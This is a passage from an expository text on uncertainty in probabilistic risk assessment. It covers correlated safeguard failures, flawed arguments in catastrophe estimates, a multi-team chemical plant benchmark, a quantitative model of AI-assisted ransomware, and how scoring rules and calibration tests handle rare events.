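Data seldom settle the value of $\beta$. Suppose the operators test both safeguards together 1,000 times and never see both fail. The chance of such a clean record is about 90% if the failures are independent, 55% if $\beta$ is 5% and 13% if it is 20%, so 1,000 clean tests would not rule out a $\beta$ of 20%. Adding safeguards also helps less than simple multiplication suggests. With independent failures, a third safeguard of the same quality would cut the probability from 1 in a million to 1 in 100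 million. If 5% of failures hit all three, the third safeguard would cut the probability only from 5.9 to 5.0 in a million.

The parameter values need judgement too. The 1 in 100 for a burst might come from a single burst in 100 years of operation, and the usual 90% confidence interval for that record runs from 0.05 to 4.7 bursts a century. The analyst can narrow the interval by adding records from other plants, but must then judge whether their pipes are similar enough, which is the same kind of problem the insurer had with Sam.

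A mistake in the model's structure can distort the estimate as much as a bad parameter. Suppose the operators take the pump out of service for maintenance 5% of the time and the analyst has forgotten this. The pump is then out of service or broken about 6% of the times the plant needs it, and the probability of an explosion rises to about 6 in a million. Collecting more data on pump breakdowns would not reveal the omission.

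The analyst also chooses the model's scope, which here includes only burst pipes. A fire that occurs once in 10,000 years, and has a 1 in 10 chance of disabling both safeguards and causing an explosion, would add 10 in a million to the risk, which is ten times the original estimate.

Finally, someone has to judge whether the model applies to the situation. The failure rates may come from tests at room temperature, while a burst pipe would fill the building with steam. Multiplying them could then give the wrong result for the accident even if every number is correct for the tests, and the formula has no term for this possibility.

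### The chance that the model is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, supply such a term. They point out that when a report calculates the probability of a catastrophe, it gives the probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If $X$ is the catastrophe and $A$ means that the argument is sound, the probability that matters is

$$P(X)=P(A)\,P(X\mid A)+\big(1-P(A)\big)\,P(X\mid \neg A)$$

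In their example, a report puts a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and thinks that even then the catastrophe would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The total is

$$10^{-9}\times 0.999+10^{-3}\times 10^{-3}\approx 1.001\times 10^{-6}$$

This is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the reader's two judgements rather than the report's calculation.

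The correction matters only when the calculated probability is very small. For the plant with two safeguards, the same two judgements would raise the estimate from 1 in a million to about 2 in a million, but they would hardly change an estimate of 10%. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in Oxford in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of far smaller probabilities, below $10^{-40}$. Such a figure is almost no guide to the actual risk, because nobody can be nearly that sure that an argument contains no mistake.

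Ord and colleagues use retraction rates as evidence of how often arguments are flawed. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. Other researchers estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this estimate as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, since many flaws never lead to a retraction. But some retractions are for misconduct, and biomedical papers are a doubtful reference class for a physicist's safety analysis.

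They also split soundness into three parts. The theory must be adequate ($T$), the model must represent the case adequately ($M$), and the calculations must be correct ($C$):

$$P(A)=P(T)\,P(M\mid T)\,P(C)$$

NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, when one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the theory but left the contribution of lithium-7 out of their model, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because the theory was incomplete, as nobody then knew that radioactive decay heats the rock.

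Ord and colleagues' main case is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the earth. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, physicists considered whether it could create "strange matter" that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. One influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in its argument. If each step has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere is about 0.3%, far larger than the upper limit the analysis put on the risk.

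The argument had a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays have produced similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the earth. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so its survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and put the risk below 1 in a trillion a year.

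So the experts had missed a flaw, as Ord and colleagues would expect, but the repaired argument still gave a negligible risk. Because a flawed argument can have a true conclusion, the formula's result depends heavily on $P(X\mid\neg A)$, the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that this is the hardest quantity to estimate. If the reader in their example had put it at 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total would be 2 in a billion instead of 1 in a million, and there are no data for choosing between the two. The formula gives a good reason not to take a tiny probability at face value, but it doesn't provide a reliable replacement.

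Ord and colleagues accept that, for ordinary probabilities, a flaw in a report could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than claimed. But a risk reported as one in a billion can be only very slightly lower, while it could be much higher. Their own argument could also be mistaken. They reply that even someone who thinks it 90% likely that reports should be taken at face value would arrive at about 1 in 10 million in the example, a hundred times the reported figure.

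A second argument for safety can reduce the problem. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN gave three reasons not to fear black holes. Several theories imply that they would decay at once. If they did not decay, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, which a black hole would have to do to be dangerous. If they could lose their charge, any that grew fast enough to threaten the earth would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

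How much protection this gives depends on whether the arguments can fail together. Suppose two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments are flawed is 1 in a million. If 5% of flaws affect both, perhaps because their authors share an assumption, the chance is about 1 in 20,000. The calculation is the same as for the valve and the pump.

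### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

To find out how much choices like those in the imaginary plant matter in professional work, organisers can give several teams the same real plant to analyse and compare their answers. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports one such experiment, the European ASSURANCE project, which ran from 1998 to 2001. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra in Italy co-ordinated it with the Risø laboratory in Denmark.

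Seven teams analysed a plant that stored ammonia in one refrigerated tank of 15,000 tonnes and ten smaller pressurised tanks. The teams came from consultancies, research institutes, a university and a regulator. All had the same documents, could join a site visit and received the same answers to their questions, but they used their own methods. Six teams calculated frequencies for a common list of accidents. The seventh counted how many separate things would have to go wrong for each accident to happen.

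The teams' frequency estimates differed enormously. One team expected the connection between a truck and its unloading arm to break or come loose about once in 270 years, while another expected this about once in 7 million years. Many of the reasons were mundane. The teams had assumed different lengths of pipe, and some had ignored that certain pipes were in use for only part of the year. They had also taken failure rates from different databases, or different rates from the same one.

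The co-ordinators then fixed values for the lengths of pipe, hours of use and number of deliveries, and the teams recalculated. For five of the accidents, the table shows the highest team's frequency divided by the lowest team's, before and after this change.

| Accident | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Rupture of a 4-inch distribution pipe | 6,800 | 44 |
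| Rupture or disconnection at the ship's unloading arm | 1,400 | 600 |
| Rupture or disconnection at the truck's unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

Most of the original disagreement about pipes, then, was about what the teams were supposed to estimate. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread as basically one to two orders of magnitude, except for the truck's unloading arm, but the spreads for the ship's arm and the truck's tank are also larger than that. The spread for the truck's tank even grew, because one team's new figure was more than 600 times its old one.

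One team's estimate for the truck's unloading arm shows how a calculation can depend mostly on judgement. The team divided the accident into four possible causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves by accident, a flange is defective, or somebody connects the flanges badly. It found failure data only for a broken arm and had to guess the other three figures, which made up most of the total. Lauridsen and colleagues call the result exceptionally pessimistic, but the team may have been right to include causes that others had left out. Without a record of such accidents, the gap between its estimate and the others does not prove it wrong.

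The teams also disagreed about what would happen after a leak. Their assumptions about how much ammonia would evaporate if a ship's tank spilled it onto the water ranged from 8% to 60%. Their estimates of the distance at which the gas would be concentrated enough to kill 1% of people ranged from 185 to 3,100 metres. They also interpreted "catastrophic rupture" of the large refrigerated tank differently. Some imagined that the tank vanished and released everything at once. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one team considered a break in 40% of the roof.

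The six teams that calculated frequencies nevertheless largely agreed on which accidents were the most and least likely. A manager deciding what to repair first might have received similar advice from any of them. But a regulator comparing a risk with a fixed limit needs the absolute numbers, and could have reached opposite decisions depending on which team did the work.

Aniello Amendola of the Ispra centre reported in 1986 that, in an earlier European benchmark exercise on the reliability of technical systems, the error ranges given by individual teams were much narrower than the differences between the teams. A team's error range reflects the uncertainty in its inputs, but doesn't account for how its answer would change under another team's assumptions. A single risk assessment can therefore look far more certain than it is.

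### From model-land to the world

Even if all seven teams had agreed, they could have shared a mistake. In *Escape from model-land*, Thompson and Smith (2019) call a hypothetical world "model-land" if people there test models only against other models and every assumption holds. A model-land probability might be the share of simulations in which a bank fails or a valve sticks. Claiming that the same thing will happen with that probability in the real world is a further step.

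Nobody can use the model to justify this step, because it gives no probability for events it leaves out. Thompson and Smith call such events "Big Surprises". For instance, many central banks used economic models with no financial sector, so a banking collapse like the one in 2007 and 2008 may have been impossible in those models.

Thompson and Smith describe two ways to leave "model-land" and draw conclusions about the real world. The first is to compare a model's predictions with what happens, which forecasters can do when they use the same model again and again. This is impossible when a question comes up only once, or when the answer will arrive long after the model is obsolete. For example, before the first nuclear test, physicists calculated whether the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and they had no earlier nuclear explosions to check their calculations against. In such cases,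 the second way is needed: experts have to judge from the model's past performance how closely it resembles reality, and say openly what it can't do.

In its 2013 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) used judgement to adjust the results of its climate models. The models, which had taken many thousands of hours of work, gave a central 90% range for the global temperature in 2100. The IPCC judged that the real temperature had only about a two in three chance of falling inside that range. This one judgement at the end raised the chance of a temperature outside the range from 10% to about 33%.

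Thompson and Smith consider this good practice, though a critic might say it lets opinion into science. Their reason is that an analyst who reports the 90% unchanged is also making a judgement, namely that the model's structure is perfect. In the notation of Ord and colleagues, that analyst has set $P(A)$ to 1. The IPCC made a less extreme assumption and stated it where readers could question it.

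It is still hard to say whether two in three was the right correction. The people who chose it had worked on the underlying models, so they knew the weaknesses well but may also have shared the blind spots. Nobody can check the figure until 2100, and even then there will be only one temperature to check it against. Thompson and Smith accept that confidence in such cases may never be as high as in forecasts that people can test repeatedly.

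More detailed modelling may not close the gap either. In the butterfly effect, a tiny error in the starting conditions grows until the forecast is useless. Thompson and Smith describe a "hawkmoth effect", in which a tiny error in the equations does the same even if the starting conditions are perfect. They add that more detail can make a complex model less accurate. This argument applies to simulations of systems that change over time, such as the atmosphere. In the chemical plant model, a 10% error in the burst rate changes the answer by only 10%, and the larger danger is that the analyst has left something out.

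### A model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Analysts have applied probabilistic risk assessment to nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle, and researchers are now trying to apply it to AI. In December 2025 SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published nine models of how AI could increase the damage from cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) describe them in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each model covers a scenario with one type of attacker, target and method, from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to states that steal secrets.

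The scenario with the most human input concerns ransomware. A group of about ten skilled criminals breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in its public-facing software. It steals the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands money. The yearly damage from all such groups is roughly

$$R=N\times a\times D\times\prod_i s_i$$

where $N$ is the number of groups, $a$ the number of attacks each attempts in a year, $D$ the damage from a successful attack, and $s_i$ the probability that the attackers complete step $i$ after completing the step before it. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of 14 aims that attackers pursue, such as gaining access to a network or moving around inside it. The modellers first estimate these quantities for a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help, and then for AI systems of increasing ability.

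Their estimate of $N$ without AI closely mixes data and judgement. Reports on one large ransomware gang gave it 193 affiliates, the groups or individuals who carry out attacks with the gang's software. The modellers assumed 150 affiliates for each of the three leading gangs and 50 for each of five others, which makes 700. They assumed that about a third of these were skilled groups of around ten people, and rounded the result to 200. They then assumed that 40% of the 200 attacked companies of the right size, which leaves 80. They reduced this to 32 using a published figure of about 40% for the share of attacks that use a second form of extortion, and then to about 10 using a survey figure of 29% for the share that begin with a break-in through a software flaw. Other plausible assumptions gave a range from 1 to 40.

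Even a published count may measure the wrong thing. One source reported 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. Given the modellers' assumptions about the number of criminals, each criminal would have had to make about 160,000 attempts that year. The modellers did not find this believable and suspected that the source had counted every fraudulent email or automated scan as an attack. They estimated that a whole group most likely makes 200 attempts a year, based on comparing reports of successful attacks with a guess at how many working days an attack takes.

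Murray and colleagues represent an AI system's ability by its results on two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench of 40 real software vulnerabilities. The modellers ordered the tasks by difficulty and asked how much an AI system would help attackers if it could solve a given task and all the easier ones. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objectively verifiable data link these measured scores to the success of real criminals.

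Experts supplied that link. The modellers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They followed a version of the IDEA protocol, a form of expert elicitation whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate":

1. Each expert studies the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits.
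2. The experts compare their answers and reasons in a discussion. In this study superforecasters led it.
3. Each expert then gives a second, final set of estimates alone.
4. The organisers combine the final estimates.

The experts choose their own level of confidence instead of being asked, for example, to "give a range that you are 90% sure of". The protocol's developers recommend this to reduce errors in how people judge their own certainty. The work is demanding. For the ransomware scenario alone, each expert had to give 50 sets of four numbers, with reasons, to cover ten quantities at five levels of AI ability.

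Murray and colleagues turned each expert's answers into probability distributions and ran simulations, drawing every quantity in a given run from the same expert. This way, if an expert is pessimistic about every quantity, the simulation reflects that, whereas mixing experts within a run would tend to average out the pessimism. Each expert had an equal chance of selection, so the experts were not weighted by proven accuracy.

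The experts' answers give some reason for caution. A careful expert whose best guess is far from the group's average should usually give a wider range, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the range averaged only 0.38 and was 0.08 for one expert. Another expert gave a value three times lower than the figure for a world without useful AI, and the modellers suspected they had overlooked that figure. The experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the probabilities of single steps.

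For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated the effect of AI in the roles of five different cybersecurity experts, and one human specialist checked for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, where both methods were available, the human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk than the model's, sometimes more than ten times as large. Who makes the estimates therefore matters as much as many of the inputs.

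It may even have affected the direction of some results. In two scenarios, current AI appeared to reduce the risk. Murray and colleagues partly attribute this to the language model's prediction that AI tools would hinder attackers. But the model's ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those for a world without AI, which included a small chance of very high values. Dropping such values lowers the average even if the attacks are unchanged.

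| Part of the ransomware model | Counts and measurements | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | Affiliates of one gang; share of break-ins through software flaws | Size of other gangs; share of skilled groups |
| Attempts per group | Reported victims | Failed attacks that nobody reports; days of work per attack |
| Ability of the AI system | Benchmark scores | Which benchmark suits which part of an attack |
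| Effect of AI on each quantity | None that link scores to real attacks | All of it, from nine experts |
| Structure | Catalogue of attackers' aims | Every step is necessary and either succeeds or fails; defenders do not adapt |

Murray and colleagues see the models as a way for experts to find out precisely where they disagree, and do not recommend using the exact numbers for decisions. Experts can't easily locate a disagreement if one calls the risk "significant" and another calls it "moderate". The models also have an advantage over a single number for the whole risk, because a specialist who rejects the estimate of ten groups can challenge that assumption directly.

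*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a companion paper by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), concedes that the models are hard to validate because few data exist on harm that AI has caused. It adds that numbers at least make failure easier to notice. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the damage does not rise, the modellers can see that the mismatch needs explaining. A smaller error would be harder to detect, because ransom payments vary greatly from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI.

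## How probability forecasts are scored, and what scores show about rare events

For probability forecasts, statisticians can work out how large an error must be before outcomes reveal it. To do so they need a scoring rule, a formula that grades a forecast once the outcome is in. The two best-known rules are penalties, so a lower score is better. Let $q$ be the stated probability and $y$ the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared distance between the two:

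$$B=(q-y)^2$$

The logarithmic score depends on the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened:

$$L=\begin{cases}-\ln q & \text{if the event happens}\\ -\ln(1-q) & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance receives a penalty of 0.09 under the Brier score and 0.36 under the log score if the event happens. If it does not, the penalties are 0.49 and 1.20.

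A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. Suppose the penalty were the distance between $q$ and $y$, without the square. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance and says so expects a penalty of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, but would expect only 0.30 by saying 0%. With rare risks, everyone would get the best expected score under this rule by saying 0%.

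Squaring the distance removes the temptation. If a forecaster believes $p$ and reports $q$, the expected Brier penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is smallest when $q=p$. The expected log penalty is $-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q)$, and its slope in $q$ is $(q-p)/\big(q(1-q)\big)$. The expected penalty therefore falls until $q$ reaches $p$ and rises afterwards, so an honest forecast minimises it too.

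### One forecast of 1% and one of 0.01%

Both rules reward honesty, but the reward can be tiny when the event is rare. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 0.01%.

| Penalty | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, forecast of 1% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 |
| Brier, forecast of 0.01% | 0.9998 | 0.00000001 |
| Log, forecast of 1% | 4.61 | 0.0101 |
| Log, forecast of 0.01% | 9.21 | 0.0001 |

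Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 0.01%. The forecasts differ by a factor of 100, but if the event does not happen, their penalties differ by only about 0.0001 under the Brier score and 0.01 under the log score. A non-event is also weak evidence about which forecast is better, because the forecasters gave it probabilities of 99% and 99.99%. Someone who had found the two forecasts equally credible should put 50.25% on the lower one after a non-event. The event would be much stronger evidence, and should move that person to 99% on the higher forecast, but both forecasters consider it unlikely.

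After one event, the forecaster who gave the lower probability needs 197 non-events to make up the difference by the Brier score and 463 by the log score. The Brier penalty for a single forecast cannot exceed 1, but the log penalty has no upper limit, so a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong gets an infinite penalty that later forecasts cannot offset.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this asymmetry inflates estimates of extinction risk. They say that a forecaster who has only a wide range in mind does best to report a figure near its upper end. They add that a proper scoring rule rewards reporting the mean of the range, while what we usually call someone's true belief may be closer to the median. The two can be far apart. If a forecaster is 90% sure that a risk is 1 in a million but thinks there is a 10% chance that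 it is 1%, the median is 1 in a million and the mean is about 1 in 1,000.

Whether 1 in 1,000 is inflated depends on its use. It is the right figure for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because average losses depend on the mean probability, but it would mislead a reader who took it for the forecaster's most likely value. The same arithmetic applies in Ord and colleagues' example, where a small chance that an argument was flawed dominated the estimate.

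A small difference in score can matter a great deal to someone who acts on the forecast. Foster and Hart (2026) point out in *Proper Calibeating* that every decision under uncertainty creates its own proper scoring rule, in which the penalty is the loss to a person who trusted the forecast. For example, a government might pay for a safety measure only if the chance of disaster exceeds 0.1%, because the measure costs a thousandth of the damage. If the true chance is 0.01%, a forecast of 1% makes the government pay ten times what the protection is worth on average. The same error makes no difference to a person who would take an umbrella only at a 20% chance of rain. But a rule that weights tail risks more heavily does not produce more events, so it cannot by itself show which forecaster was right.

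### Calibration and the ability to tell cases apart

The average Brier score has two parts. To separate them, put all forecasts with the same stated probability in one group. Let group $k$ contain $n_k$ of the $N$ forecasts, with stated probability $q_k$, and let $r_k$ be the share of its events that happened. Then

$$\bar B=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(q_k-r_k)^2+\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}\,r_k(1-r_k)$$

The first sum measures calibration and is zero if every stated probability matches the observed frequency. The second sum, which Foster and Hart call refinement, measures how well the forecaster has sorted likely events from unlikely ones. It is zero if each group contains only events that happened or only events that did not. Foster and Hart show that other proper scoring rules can be split in a similar way.

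Suppose it rains on 30 of 100 days. Anna forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day. Ben forecasts 70% on 40 days, and it rains on 24 of them. He forecasts 20% on the other 60 days, and it rains on 6 of them.

| | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

Anna is perfectly calibrated and Ben's forecasts are always ten percentage points too high, but Ben has the better score and is more useful to anyone planning a picnic. A listener who knows Ben's record can also correct his error by reading his 70% as 60% and his 20% as 10%, which lowers his score to 0.15. Anna's forecasts can't be improved this way because she gives the same one every day.

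Anna has only reported the base rate, the event's overall frequency, and anyone who knows that rate can be calibrated in this way. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023) therefore recommends using the Brier score rather than the calibration score to identify expertise.

Forecasters can get good Brier scores on rare events without being able to tell dangerous cases from safe ones. If a certain kind of accident happens in 1 case out of 200, a forecaster who always says 0.5% scores 0.004975, and one who always says 0% scores 0.005. Both are close to the perfect score of 0. Reviewers can interpret such a score only by comparing it with the score from always forecasting the base rate.

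Calibration across a mixed set of questions can also hide errors on the ones that matter most. Suppose a forecaster answers 995 ordinary questions well and gives each of five catastrophes a 10% chance when the true chance is near zero. The five errors add only half an event to the expected total, which may be in the hundreds. Höltgen shows that calibration lets people predict their total gains and losses if it holds separately within each set of events with equal stakes. Calibration on ordinary questions doesn't meet that condition for catastrophes.

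### What a calibration failure proves

Failing a calibration test is more informative than passing one. Dawid proved that a forecaster whose beliefs are coherent must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. This holds if the forecaster either learns each outcome before making the next forecast or thinks the other cases have no bearing on the present one. So if the long-run frequencies do not match the forecasts, something has happened that the forecaster's beliefs ruled out, which discredits those beliefs.

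Human forecasters can be badly miscalibrated. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on political and economic pundits between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave probabilities of 65% to good outcomes that occurred 15% of the time. Pessimists gave 70% to bad outcomes that occurred 12% of the time. Both errors are large enough to see without subtle statistics.

Dawid's stricter tests compare forecasts with frequencies on any subset of days that the forecaster could have picked out beforehand. These tests are much harder to pass, and he notes that no forecasting system can be sure of passing all of them. But even they can't check an individual forecast, because they concern what happens as the sequence grows without limit. A forecaster could change any finite number of forecasts, including the only one about a catastrophe, and still pass.

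### How an ignorant forecaster can pass

A forecaster can pass a test without reporting any beliefs. The simplest test compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of the event. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a strategy that passes this test without any knowledge of the subject. The forecaster keeps a running total of forecasts minus outcomes, then forecasts 50% if the total is zero, 0% if it is positive, and 100% if it is negative.

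After the first day, the total is always plus or minus one half, so after 1,000 days the average forecast is within 0.05 percentage points of the frequency of rain. If the weather alternates between dry and wet, starting with a dry day, the forecaster is completely wrong every day from the second onwards and still passes. His Brier score would be close to 1, which would reveal the failure immediately, as would a separate check of the days on which he said 0%.

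That stricter form of calibration, in which each stated probability must match its own frequency, can also be faked, though less easily. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, studied it as a game against an opponent who chooses the weather. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the opponent can prevent calibration by choosing rain whenever the rule puts the chance of rain below 50%, and sunshine otherwise. But a forecaster who picks each forecast partly at random can become calibrated in the long run, with a probability as close to 1 as anyone likes, whatever weather the opponent chooses.

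Their 2011 review gives a short proof. If the opponent had to announce in advance the odds of every possible sequence of weather, the forecaster could use them to calculate each day's chance of rain and round it, for example to the nearest 10%. These forecasts would be calibrated, apart from the rounding and some luck. The minimax theorem of game theory applies to games in which two players have opposite interests, have a finite number of strategies and can randomise. It guarantees that the forecaster has a single randomised strategy that does just as well without the announcement.

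The result holds only if the questions come in a sequence and the forecaster learns each answer before making the next forecast. The opponent may know the strategy and everything that has happened so far, but not the random draw behind the current forecast. The sequence also has to be long. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) report in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that with known randomised strategies, the calibration error after $T$ forecasts shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, so cutting it to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many forecasts.

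### Sandroni's theorem and its limits

A tester might hope to solve the problem with a better test. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that a large class of tests cannot do it. The theorem covers every test with two properties:

- The tester reaches a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts, using only the forecasts and the outcomes.
- Whatever process produces the outcomes, a forecaster who reports its true probabilities passes with high probability, say 95%.

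For any such test, a forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the subject can also pass with 95% probability, whatever happens. Keeping the test secret does not help much because, as Foster and Vohra explain, the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among known tests, and a mixture of good tests is itself a good test. Shmaya later extended the result to tests that may run for ever, as long as they meet a mild mathematical condition (being Borel functions of the predictions and outcomes).

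In Olszewski and Sandroni's 2008 paper, the tester has more information, because the forecaster must provide a complete theory at the start, giving the probability of rain after every possible history of weather. Even so, an ignorant forecaster can pass almost as reliably as an informed one if two conditions hold. The test must rarely reject the true theory, and it must be "future-independent", meaning that a decision to reject a theory may depend only on the outcomes and the theory's predictions up to that point.

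A tester can do better by also using the rest of the theory. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, constructed a test that uses predictions such as "if it rains tomorrow, it will also rain the day after" before anyone knows whether it will rain tomorrow. The true theory passes with probability 1, and for every random strategy there are sequences of outcomes on which that strategy is certain to fail. The set of those sequences is topologically large, but that doesn't make them likely. Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that an ignorant expert will probably fail, and they don't confidently recommend the test.

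Another option is to limit what forecasters may claim. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) concerns theories in which the order of the outcomes does not affect their probability. With that restriction, a tester who sees only forecasts and outcomes can use a test that every ignorant strategy fails for a topologically large set of processes.

These theorems matter if someone offers calibration as proof of expertise. Olszewski and Sandroni imagine a client who pays an expert for a theory and fines him if the theory fails a test. If the test can be manipulated, even a very pessimistic expert who knows nothing will accept the contract, because he can be nearly sure of passing.

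These results are less of a threat to forecasting tournaments. Sandroni's second condition forces a tester to be lenient. If the events are tosses of a fair coin, someone who knows the true probabilities has an expected Brier score of 0.25 and would fail a test with a pass mark of 0.20. Tournament organisers rank people on the same questions instead of setting such a pass mark, and whoever is closer to the true probabilities has the better expected score. In 2009 Olszewski and Sandroni did not know whether their results extended to several experts.

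The strategies also depend on a steady supply of outcomes. Someone who forecasts human extinction has none to react to, so neither the strategies nor the test is any use there. The theorems show only that good calibration by itself cannot rule out ignorance, not that forecasters with good calibration are usually ignorant.

### Two forecasters who differ only below 1%

Tail risks, those with a very low probability, are a problem even with honest forecasters and a proper scoring rule. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G. The true probabilities of the events are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them exactly. F always reports the true probability. G does the same, except that G reports 1% for any event with a probability below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts a tester would need from each forecaster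 for a 95% chance that F gets the better average score.

Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that telling F from G would take about a hundred million forecasts with the log score and a trillion with the Brier score. Let $\epsilon$ be G's lowest forecast, here 0.01. F and G differ only on events with a probability below $\epsilon$, which make up a share $\epsilon$ of all events. On those events, F's expected advantage is of the order of $\epsilon$ by the log score and $\epsilon^2$ by the Brier score, so over all events it is of the order of $\epsilon^2$ and $\epsilon^3$. Luck makes individual scores vary, with a variance they put at about 0.1, so the random error in an average of $N$ scores is about $\sqrt{0.1/N}$. This error is smaller than F's advantage only if $N$ is of the order of at least $1/\epsilon^4$ for the log score and $1/\epsilon^6$ for the Brier score. They conclude that systematic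 overestimation of tail risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

The argument depends on F and G forecasting different sets of events, in which case most of the variation in their scores comes from one of them having had luckier questions. If both answer the same questions, that luck cancels out, because they get exactly the same penalty on the 99% of questions where they give the same forecast.

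The following calculation is this reference's own. It keeps Narayanan and Kapoor's evenly spread probabilities but gives F and G the same questions, and it assumes that the outcomes are independent. Let $D$ be G's penalty minus F's on one question, so that a positive $D$ favours F. For an event with true probability $p<\epsilon$, the Brier score gives

$$D=\begin{cases}\epsilon^2-p^2 & \text{if the event does not happen}\\ \epsilon^2-p^2-2(\epsilon-p) & \text{if it does}\end{cases}$$

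F gains a little on most of these questions and loses more on the few where the event happens. The expected value of $D$ is $(\epsilon-p)^2$. Averaging over all questions, including those on which $D$ is zero, gives F's mean advantage $m$. Nearly all the variance $v$ comes from events that happen:

$$m=\int_0^\epsilon(\epsilon-p)^2\,dp=\frac{\epsilon^3}{3},\qquad v\approx\int_0^\epsilon 4p(\epsilon-p)^2\,dp=\frac{\epsilon^4}{3}$$

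The same steps for the log score give

$$m\approx\int_0^\epsilon\left[p\ln\frac{p}{\epsilon}+\epsilon-p\right]dp=\frac{\epsilon^2}{4},\qquad v\approx\int_0^\epsilon p\ln^2\frac{p}{\epsilon}\,dp=\frac{\epsilon^2}{4}$$

If F's total lead after $N$ questions roughly follows a normal distribution, F is ahead with a probability of 95% when the expected lead $Nm$ is 1.645 times its standard deviation $\sqrt{Nv}$. This means

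$$N=\frac{1.645^2\,v}{m^2}\approx\frac{10.8}{\epsilon^2}\ \text{(log)}\quad\text{or}\quad\frac{8.1}{\epsilon^2}\ \text{(Brier)}$$

At $\epsilon=1\%$ that is about 108,000 questions under the log score and 81,000 under the Brier score, so the log score no longer has an advantage. F's average lead is still much smaller under the Brier score, but so is the random variation, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor assumed about the same variation for both scores.

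Most of these questions are unnecessary, because F and G disagree only about events rarer than 1%, which make up about 1 in 100 of the questions. The test needs only those, roughly 1,100 questions under the log score and 800 under the Brier score. A tester can find them without knowing any true probabilities, by comparing F's forecasts with G's.

The normal approximation somewhat understates how many questions are needed. The events have an average probability of 0.5%, so only four or five of them would happen, and a normal distribution describes such small counts poorly. Treating the count as a Poisson variable, the usual model for rare independent events, raises the requirement to about $14/\epsilon^2$ tail questions (about 1,400) for the log score and $10/\epsilon^2$ (about 1,000) for the Brier score. That is a lot of work, but some subjects supply enough questions. A forecaster who gives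 the chance of a coup in each of about 190 countries every month answers more than 2,000 questions a year, most of them about events with probabilities well below 1%.

### How far the problem remains

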